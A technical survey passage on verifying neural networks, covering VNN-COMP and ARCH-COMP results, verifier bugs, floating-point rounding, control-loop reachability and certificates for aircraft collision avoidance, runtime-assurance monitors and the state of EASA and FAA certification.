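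A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and running out of time scored zero. Guessing therefore improves a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. α,β-CROWN came first on the regular benchmarks with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The α,β-CROWN team says its tool has won every year since 2021.

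The table compares α,β-CROWN with PyRAT, an abstract interpretation tool from CEA List, the French institute that also develops Frama-C. "Solved" includes proofs and counterexamples. The last three rows come from the extended benchmarks.

| Task of the network | Weights and constants | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 91% |
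| Avoid collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 99% |
| Estimate the life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% | 100% |
| Classify small images (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 85% | 82% |
| Classify images into 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88% | 52% |
| Classify images into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 65% | 43% |
| Classify images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 63% | 42% |
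| Older problems made harder (Relusplitter) | 13,000–625,000 | 220 | 78% | 35% |
| Classify large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 78% |

Altogether α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. Excluding safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 ReLU units each, lowers the share to 92%. However, the organisers of the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks had removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so these rows understate how well the tools would do on a random sample.

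The number of weights in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network, but some of its problems are easier because they allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their problems unsolved, even though the benchmark uses a reduced number of layers to make verification feasible. Transformers involve more kinds of nonlinear calculation than a ReLU network. Relusplitter rewrites a network without changing what it computes, so that units that were always on or always off in the input region can now switch. PyRAT's low score on Relusplitter shows how much the tools depend on units that stay fixed.

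In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the competition held in Lisbon that year. The organisers again supplied standard formats and ran all the tools on the same cloud service, to compare how fast the tools are and how large a network they can handle.

### Verifiers that give wrong answers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs themselves. For most VNN-COMP problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another claims a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If it violates the property, the proof is wrong. A wrong proof therefore goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

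One benchmark hides a counterexample in each of its 50 problems, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug in the verifier. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs, and CORA reported 18. Under the main scoring rule, these 30 answers each earned 10 points instead of a penalty. The organisers are considering using known answers to judge such problems in future.

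They also calculated the scores under a second rule, which accepts a counterexample if it falls short of violating the property by at most a millionth. Under this rule, all 30 proofs count as wrong. The ranking on CIFAR-100 changed too. The tool NNV had come first there by reporting 190 proofs out of 200, but α,β-CROWN had found 29 counterexamples in the same set, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs had to conflict with one. Under the second rule, 19 counted as wrong and NNV came last. NNV's developers say that for larger networks it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the result.

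α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and describes its own proofs as unsound, had 55 under the main rule and 437 under the second.

For certification, a better safeguard would be a proof that a small separate program can check, like the certificates that Rockwell Collins studied for model checkers. Some network verifiers already produce such proofs, but they can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing unnecessary steps cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, though verification itself took 7% to 20% longer. VNN-COMP's organisers call compulsory proofs a long-term goal.

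### From real numbers to running code

Proofs about networks usually treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers. A computer rounds after almost every operation, typically to 32 bits and on some hardware to 16 or 8. Manino and colleagues show the consequence with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

Over the real numbers, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. This happens because the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers doubles at 16. The second input is three of the smaller steps above 15, so adding 1 should give a number three of those steps above 16. No such 32-bit number exists, so the computer rounds up to four steps, which makes the denominator too large and lowers the result. A correct proof that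 SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers therefore does not hold for the code.

The order of additions also affects the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add up a layer's terms in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. At VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the one used to check them, so the organisers tried the second scoring rule.

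These differences are tiny, and a proof can still hold despite them if it leaves a margin. If a verifier shows that the winning class leads by at least 0.01, and rounding shifts each score by at most 0.001, the answer can't change. The C code generated for DAIDALUS uses a similar margin. But somebody has to prove the bound on rounding for the actual code and processor, and the verifier's own calculations must round safely too. PyRAT's developers say its calculations do. Manino and colleagues, citing earlier attacks on verifiers, warn that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs.

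One could instead verify the network's C code directly, with tools that model every rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools, using the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP. They wrote 912 C programs, each designed to have a known correct answer, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights and constants.

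On average the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer. Many networks also call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose results vary in the last digits depending on the library. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions improved their results only slightly.

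Most of the tools improved sharply between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the programs. SV-COMP has included the new set of programs since its 2026 edition. For now, the tools that can handle millions of weights mostly analyze a version of the network that no computer runs exactly, while those that analyze the real code can handle only small pieces of a network.

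### What a robustness proof leaves open about perception

A robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for images near a given image as for the image itself, whether or not that answer is correct. The two transformers in VNN-COMP classified only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly. Their robustness problems allowed each colour value to change by 1/255, one step of brightness in a normal digital image.

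Proving that a network is robust around each of 200 images does not prove that it will be robust around the next one. An engineer who concludes that it will be is generalising from a sample, as testers do. Each proof covers far more images than a single test, but a person could barely tell those images apart.

Engineers worry about much larger changes, such as rain, low sun or a pedestrian in an unusual position. VNN-COMP's MetaRoom benchmark models the movement of a camera indoors, which is closer to what a robot encounters. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

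For larger changes, the property itself is hard to write. Nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why networks are trained for the task. One solution is to add a second network that generates images. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network then uses the picture to estimate the distance. A verifier can treat both networks as one program and prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small range of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 21 problems in this benchmark.

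This property is about the distance to the vehicle, which is what matters. But it covers only pictures the generator can produce, and it relies on the generator drawing the vehicle where it should. The generator, which is also a trained network, therefore becomes part of the trusted base.

Text raises the same problem. In the safeNLP benchmark, a large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A proof shows that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but not that the next user's wording will fall inside it. That depends on the language model, which the proof doesn't cover.

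The ACAS Xu properties avoid these difficulties because their inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. The proofs take those values as given, so if another part of the aircraft computes them from a camera image, the proofs don't cover whether it reads the image correctly.

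## Proving a control loop that contains a neural network

In 2017, researchers checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as that the network orders a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that an aircraft whose network satisfies such a property can still collide. The turn may be too slow. It also changes the angle to the intruder, so a second later the network receives different inputs and may order something else. Safety depends on the whole *control loop*, in which each output moves the vehicle and the vehicle's new state becomes the next input.

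### Following a set of states forward

*Reachability analysis* calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the system can enter from given starting states. For a loop with a network in it, a tool repeats three steps:

1. Bound the outputs that the network can produce for the current set of states.
2. Move the set through the physical model for one control period.
3. Check whether the new set touches the unsafe region, and if not, start again from the new set.

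Suppose a drone should hover at a fixed height, and x is its error in metres. Once a second a network reads x and outputs a correction u, which moves the drone to x + u. The network always outputs −x/2, so the error really halves every second. The drone starts between 0.8 and 1 metre too high and must never be 2 metres off. A tool that stores plain intervals calculates:

```
            correction u      new error x + u     true error
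second 1:   [-0.5, -0.4]      [0.3, 0.6]          [0.4, 0.5]
second 2:   [-0.3, -0.15]     [0, 0.45]           [0.2, 0.25]
second 3:   [-0.225, 0]       [-0.225, 0.45]      [0.1, 0.125]
```

The calculated range gets 50% wider every second because intervals don't record how the correction depends on the error. In the eighth second, the range passes 2 metres and the tool raises a false alarm.

Splitting the starting range into ten pieces and following each one separately delays the false alarm until the fourteenth second. Each further tenfold split delays it by only another five or six seconds. The number of pieces also multiplies with each additional uncertain value, as it does for a network's inputs.

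Carrying linear formulas, as in bound propagation, removes the error in this example. Most current tools do something similar, but nonlinear physics and units that switch on or off still add some error at every step.

### Ten seconds of VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is a set of neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes it as open-source logic loosely modelled on ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Results about VerticalCAS therefore do not apply directly to equipment in service. VerticalCAS is a benchmark in ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify whole control loops. The competition's latest results appear in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

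The benchmark has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has five hidden layers of 20 units and three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. The highest of its nine outputs determines the new advisory, which selects the network that runs a second later.

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. At the start, the pilot's aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending towards it, 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds.

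The report prints the advisories in feet per second, for example "Climb at least 1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, give them in feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. The starting climb rates must be in feet per second, because the benchmark's equations multiply them by one second to get a change in feet. The mistake could matter in code because the simulated pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with the advisory, and a program that compared 25 with 1,500 would never detect compliance.

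For most advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations each second. The tools simplified this by assuming either that the pilot always picks the middle one or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together:

| Starting climb rate | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| −22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
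| −25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach, two of the four tools, obtained all eight results, each in under half a second. JuliaReach obtained the four in the middle column, and immrax reported none.

A hand calculation for −22.5 feet per second, starting 129 feet apart, shows how close these cases are. Suppose the network keeps ordering the pilot to stop descending. With the middle acceleration, about 9.4 ft/s², the gap shrinks to 102.8 feet after two seconds and then grows. With the weakest, about 8.1 ft/s², it shrinks to 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 after three.

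A violation here is not yet a near mid-air collision, because after ten seconds the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and they could move apart vertically in that time. The proofs are also narrower than the benchmark's original requirement, which covers every choice the pilot might make. Pilots can respond differently each second, which allows up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, and the tools checked at most two.

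### Results across the competition

The 12 benchmarks of 2026 comprise 23 problems, including the eight for VerticalCAS. The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units. Not every tool reported a result for every problem:

| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
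| immrax | 4 or 5 | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The immrax figures are uncertain because the report lists one benchmark as violated in its table but as proved in its text. CORA's proof for a cart that balances a pole covers only a reduced set of starting states. At least one tool settled each benchmark except the cart and spacecraft docking, if the simplified VerticalCAS counts.

The training method can make a controller easier to verify. One benchmark has two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. The developers trained one in the ordinary way and the other with a method that updates the weights from whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network but only 25 for the set-trained one. CORA needed 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2 seconds for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained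 network.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that tightens as the distance shrinks, and must obey it for 40 seconds. It starts 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes. Simulations suggested that the controller was safe, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded only with half the range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably adds to it, because its fastest and closest state has a speed of 0.396 metres per second where the limit is 0.403, which leaves almost no room for over-approximation.

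### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to verify the 45 ACAS Xu networks for every encounter the system was designed for, not just a small starting set. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, headings and speeds before a network runs. That leaves a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one instead of calculating bounds, which works for networks of any size or type. They then searched backwards:

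1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small sets, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the turn in progress.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states there, and keep only those for which a network orders that turn.
4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

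If no states are left for any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, and used finer rounding when the collision did not recur.

They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. They also checked for collisions only once a second. Most of these assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, so a collision found under them is strong evidence against the networks.

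The search usually found one in less than a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached from behind a slow aircraft. On their original courses, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The system ordered a series of right turns that took the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other.

In another, the aircraft switched from a left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder had passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. This changed one of the network's inputs completely, though the physical situation had barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

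For comparison, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. Each batch produced about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but most produced none when the altitudes were converging. The random tests also missed the more surprising cases. At equal altitude, they produced collisions only with intruders faster than 927 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390 feet per second.

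Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only if it rounds its inputs in flight, a design they suggest could be attractive for certification. They checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Even the lowest speed in that range, about 680 miles per hour, is faster than airliners normally cruise.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A forward proof covers a fixed period, such as ten seconds. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a *certificate*, a function V that assigns a number to every state. A *barrier function* shows that the system never enters an unsafe region, because V would have to rise above a threshold that it can't cross. A *Lyapunov function* shows that the system reaches its goal, because V keeps falling until the system gets there. These two functions play the same roles as the invariant and variant of a program loop.

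Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two in three conditions, for some α greater than β and some positive ε:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one control step lowers V by at least ε.

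For the drone, V can be the size of the error, |x|. It starts at 1 or less, so β is 1. An error of 2 metres is unsafe, so α is 2. Let the goal be an error of at most 0.1 metres. Outside the goal, halving the error lowers V by at least 0.05, which serves as ε. V therefore never rises above 1, and the drone is guaranteed to reach the goal within 18 seconds, although it actually takes at most four. The proof considers a single step from every relevant state, so no approximation error builds up from one step to the next.

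Finding V is much harder for a realistic system. Mandal and colleagues trained a second network to serve as V for a docking controller. A verifier searched for states that broke the conditions. The team added points near those states to the training data and retrained both networks, repeating the process until the verifier found no more. This worked within 12 hours only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. They extended the range to 11 metres by training five controllers in sequence, each of which brings the spacecraft into the region where the previous one is known to work. Producing all five took about 5.7 hours.

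Each of these controllers had only two hidden layers of 20 units and started much closer than in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, so that benchmark remains unsolved. But on a similar docking task, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantee, while certificates could prove both safety and arrival.

The guarantee of arrival can still be weak. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so if V could fall from 1 to −10, the proof would guarantee docking only within 110 million steps. In simulation, controllers of similar size docked in about 50 or 60 steps.

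Teuber and colleagues start from a control rule already proved safe. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at v metres per second and can brake at b metres per second squared. It can avoid a collision only if the gap is more than v²/(2b), which is 40 metres when v is 20 and b is 5. A safe rule allows any acceleration that will still leave enough room to brake at the next control step. They then only have to check that the network obeys the rule in every state where the gap is large enough. This check involves only the network, but it's enough to prove safety because the proof of the rule already covers the car's movement.

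They applied this method to larger VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 units, and assumed that the intruder stays level. Leaving aside clear-of-conflict advisories, they proved that the networks for two of the eight previous advisories are safe for unlimited time, and they found collisions for the other six. In one case, the network changed a climb advisory to a descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

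### Assumptions about the physical model

Both reachability analysis and certificates depend on equations for how the vehicle moves. The drone's proof assumed still air. If wind can shift the drone by up to 0.5 metres a second, an error of 1 metre can become at most 0.5 + 0.5 metres, so the error still never exceeds 1 metre. But the drone may never get within 0.1 metres of its target height, and a stronger wind could push the error past 1 metre. Mandal and colleagues' proofs assume a 12-kilogram spacecraft moving in two dimensions, with thrusters that deliver exactly the commanded force.

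Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe when the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

Even an assumption about timing can reverse a result. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a neural network controls a pendulum and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and under that assumption the same controller failed. Engineers can also evaluate a certificate during operation, when the vehicle's actual movements may differ from the model.

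## Limiting a learned component at run time and getting it approved

Engineers who can't prove that a neural network controls a vehicle safely can still use it if a simpler system can take over in time. *Runtime assurance* is a design in which a simple checked monitor replaces an unproved component's output when safety requires it. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, has an unproved controller, a simple proved fallback controller, a monitor and a switch between the two controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running.

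The fallback doesn't have to do the unproved controller's job. For example, a network might drive a car through traffic, while the fallback can only brake to a stop. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose the car is travelling towards an obstacle at a steady 20 m/s. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the moment the car reaches the switching point and the moment the brakes take effect. The car then needs:

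```
during the delay:   20 * 0.3         =  6 m
while braking:      20^2 / (2 * 4)   = 50 m
total:                                 56 m
```

The switch must therefore come at least 56 metres before the obstacle. The monitor preserves the invariant that the fallback can still stop the car in time. At 50 metres the fallback could no longer prevent a collision, even though the network may have done nothing visibly wrong.

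Sensor errors and the network's own behaviour enlarge the distance:

| Situation | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Steady speed, exact sensors | 56.0 m |
| The distance reading may be 2 m too long | 58.0 m |
| The network may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the delay | 59.1 m |
| The speed reading may be 1 m/s too low | 61.4 m |
| All three | 66.7 m |

If the car is accelerating, it reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes act. The monitor has to allow for this because nobody has proved that the network won't accelerate. The 0.3 seconds must also include any wait for the monitor's next check.

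Few vehicles have such a simple formula, and engineers have to design a switching rule for each system. When a vehicle's movement is complicated, the monitor can calculate a reachable set during operation, provided the calculation finishes in time.

### What must be proved, and when

Engineers must prove that the fallback keeps the vehicle safe starting from any state in which it can receive control. They must also prove that the monitor never switches too late, whatever the network commands before the fallback takes over. The monitor must be able to trigger the switch even if the network's software crashes or loops forever, which requires the kind of isolation seL4 provides. None of these proofs depends on the network's internal workings.

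Engineers disagree about how much of this to prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive proof of the fallback, monitor and decision logic. Another assumes nothing about the fallback and checks its plans during operation. In the car, each plan could be to follow the network's next command and then brake to a stop. If the monitor finds the plan safe, it stores the plan and lets the command through. Otherwise, the car carries out the rest of the last stored plan.

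*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this second kind is safe. In one case study, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. It lets the fallback be a powerful controller that nobody could verify beforehand, but the check must be correct and fast, and the system needs one safe plan before it starts.

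NASA's Copilot is a language for writing monitors. An engineer states a condition on streams of sensor values, and Copilot's compiler produces C code that runs in fixed memory and predictable time. Copilot accepts FRET's past-time formulas as input, so a requirement in restricted English can become a monitor without hand-written C. In an early trial, Copilot monitors on a small uncrewed aircraft compared readings from several airspeed sensors and detected hardware and software faults. Copilot supplies only the monitor, so designers still have to provide a safe response to its warnings.

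### How a proved fallback can still fail

If the network and the monitor share a camera that misses an obstacle, neither will brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Even then, a camera and a radar may fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

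There may also be no safe fallback. If the obstacle first appears 40 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 11 m/s even if the monitor reacts at once. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², switching to the fallback 56 metres from the obstacle will still result in a collision at 10 m/s. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying safely for as long as necessary.

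Larger margins cause more needless switches. Suppose the network normally starts braking 64 metres from an obstacle, at a comfortable 3.5 m/s². The vehicle would stop with about 7 metres to spare, but a monitor set to 66.7 metres would override the network every time.

In the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the pilot plays the role of the unproved controller, and the system pulls up if it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. Its designers took interference seriously enough to put doing no harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of avoiding collisions. In 2016 the system recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn.

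In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control for good once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for handing control back and retrains the network on the situations that caused the switch. The paper tests this approach on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas controller. Retraining may reduce later switches to the fallback, but it also produces a network that nobody has assessed.

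### Checking a certificate during operation

Mandal and colleagues had to verify their docking certificates in every relevant state before use. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check only the states a vehicle could reach soon. Their monitor takes a trained barrier function and the vehicle's thrust limits, and needs no access to the controller.

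At each step the monitor calculates a reachable set for a fixed time ahead. If the set contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise it finds the boundary that the barrier function is supposed to stop the vehicle from crossing, and checks the certificate's conditions along the part inside the set. The barrier function is a ReLU network, so the monitor can divide the boundary into pieces on which every unit is fixed on or off. On each piece the check is a small set of linear inequalities.

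Suppose the monitor observes the vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the fallback needs 5 seconds to act. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result must remain valid until the next result arrives, up to 0.1 seconds later. The monitor must therefore look 5.2 seconds ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated a satellite approaching another from 323 random starting states:

| Certificate network | Verification in advance | Runs with a warning, looking 4 s ahead | Runs with a warning, looking 20 s ahead |
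|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Proved in 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Proved in 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Refuted in 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found flaws in the 8-layer certificate, which verification in advance had run out of time to check. A flaw anywhere in the part being checked triggers a warning, even if the satellite isn't about to leave the safe region. Looking further ahead enlarges the reachable set, so the monitor has more to check and can find more flaws. With the 16-layer certificate and a 20-second horizon, a fallback would have interrupted 56% of the runs.

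The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, but the soundness proof requires every check to finish within 0.1 seconds, so a real spacecraft would need a bound on the worst-case time. Henzinger and colleagues note that the monitor may have many more pieces to check near the boundary, and that the fallback may not always react in time.

### Safety nets for a known policy

Some networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, only compress a table that already contains the right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare such a network with its table at every point and store the network's mistakes in a smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the smaller table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

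The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, used the tables of two open-source systems. HCAS recommends turns, and VCAS, which is the VerticalCAS system from the control-loop benchmark, recommends climbs and descents. Both use a separate network for each previous advisory, and HCAS also splits its input according to the time left before the aircraft are closest.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
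| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Total size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Total size with the stored mistakes | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

With the stored mistakes, each system agrees with its table at every grid point. It rounds inputs between grid points to the nearest one. In HCAS, grid points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and, at the largest distances, 8,000 feet apart in distance. An earlier safety-net study used formal tools to check continuous regions instead, but only for one time value and one pair of aircraft speeds.

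Christensen and colleagues compare their memory use with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS Xu table, but that table covers a much larger system. Storing one byte for the best advisory at each of their grid points would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage could shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the checking method than for a saving in memory.

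They state no firm size limit, but estimate that the full aircraft systems would have about 130 million grid points per network for vertical advice and 1.2 billion for horizontal advice. If the number of networks and the share of mistakes stayed the same, storing the horizontal system's mistakes would take about 2.2 GB even in the compact format, over four times the 512 MB in a recent flight computer. The vertical system's mistakes would take about 0.44 GB and barely fit. On these assumptions, the method becomes impractical somewhere between 100 million and a billion points per network. It could not work for camera images, which have far too many possible values and no table of correct answers.

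Agreement with a table also doesn't prove that the table's advice prevents collisions. Proving that requires analyzing the control loop, as Bak and Tran did.

### Where the regulators stand

Neither EASA nor the FAA has a finished general standard for approving learned components in aircraft. EASA released Issue 02 of its concept paper in March 2024 and proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention, and it was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). EASA had also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation.

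*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes what applicants can do in the meantime. EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects. At first it accepts only networks trained before use on labelled examples, and it excludes levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. An applicant can't claim a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system, so adding a monitor may not by itself reduce the evidence required for the network.

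The three authors work for aircraft and equipment makers. They expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved system.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) favours starting with low-risk uses and networks that no longer change once in service, which would exclude the retraining in Phan and colleagues' design. The FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is level D, the lowest level with any safety effect, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The agreement is a useful precedent for the paperwork but gives little indication of how the FAA would treat a network that controls an aircraft.

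Industry and regulators are also writing a joint standard, which SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026.

### What replaces traceability

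DO-178C requires code to be traceable to requirements, but a reviewer can't trace a network's weights this way. EASA therefore asks for *learning assurance*, which covers how the developers obtained the weights and what the finished network does.

The developers first define the conditions in which the network will operate. They then show that their data covers those conditions without important gaps and that its labels are correct. They record every step from the raw data to the finished network, so that an auditor can trace how a particular version was produced. They test the network's performance on separate data, check that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output, and show that moving the network to the aircraft's computer hasn't changed its behaviour.

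This record can help an engineer trace an error to mislabelled data, but it doesn't explain why the network does something nobody asked for, which traceability from requirements to code is meant to expose. EASA therefore also asks for evidence that the network will perform well on new inputs, including a numerical bound on how much worse it might do on them. EASA acknowledges that the usual theoretical bounds are too loose for large networks. A safety net avoids the problem because it checks every permitted input. Christensen and colleagues argue, from their own reading of the guidance, that this meets EASA's objective.

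### A number instead of a proof

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify networks statistically. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the network must tolerate. The developer then estimates the probability with two existing tools:

1. For one correctly classified input, RoMA creates random variations within the permitted range and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong class.
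2. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
3. It uses that distribution to calculate how often a wrong score would cross a chosen threshold.
4. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of the same category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The network passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's limit. The method needs no access to the weights, and anyone can repeat the test. The authority must also state publicly how much risk it accepts. On small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

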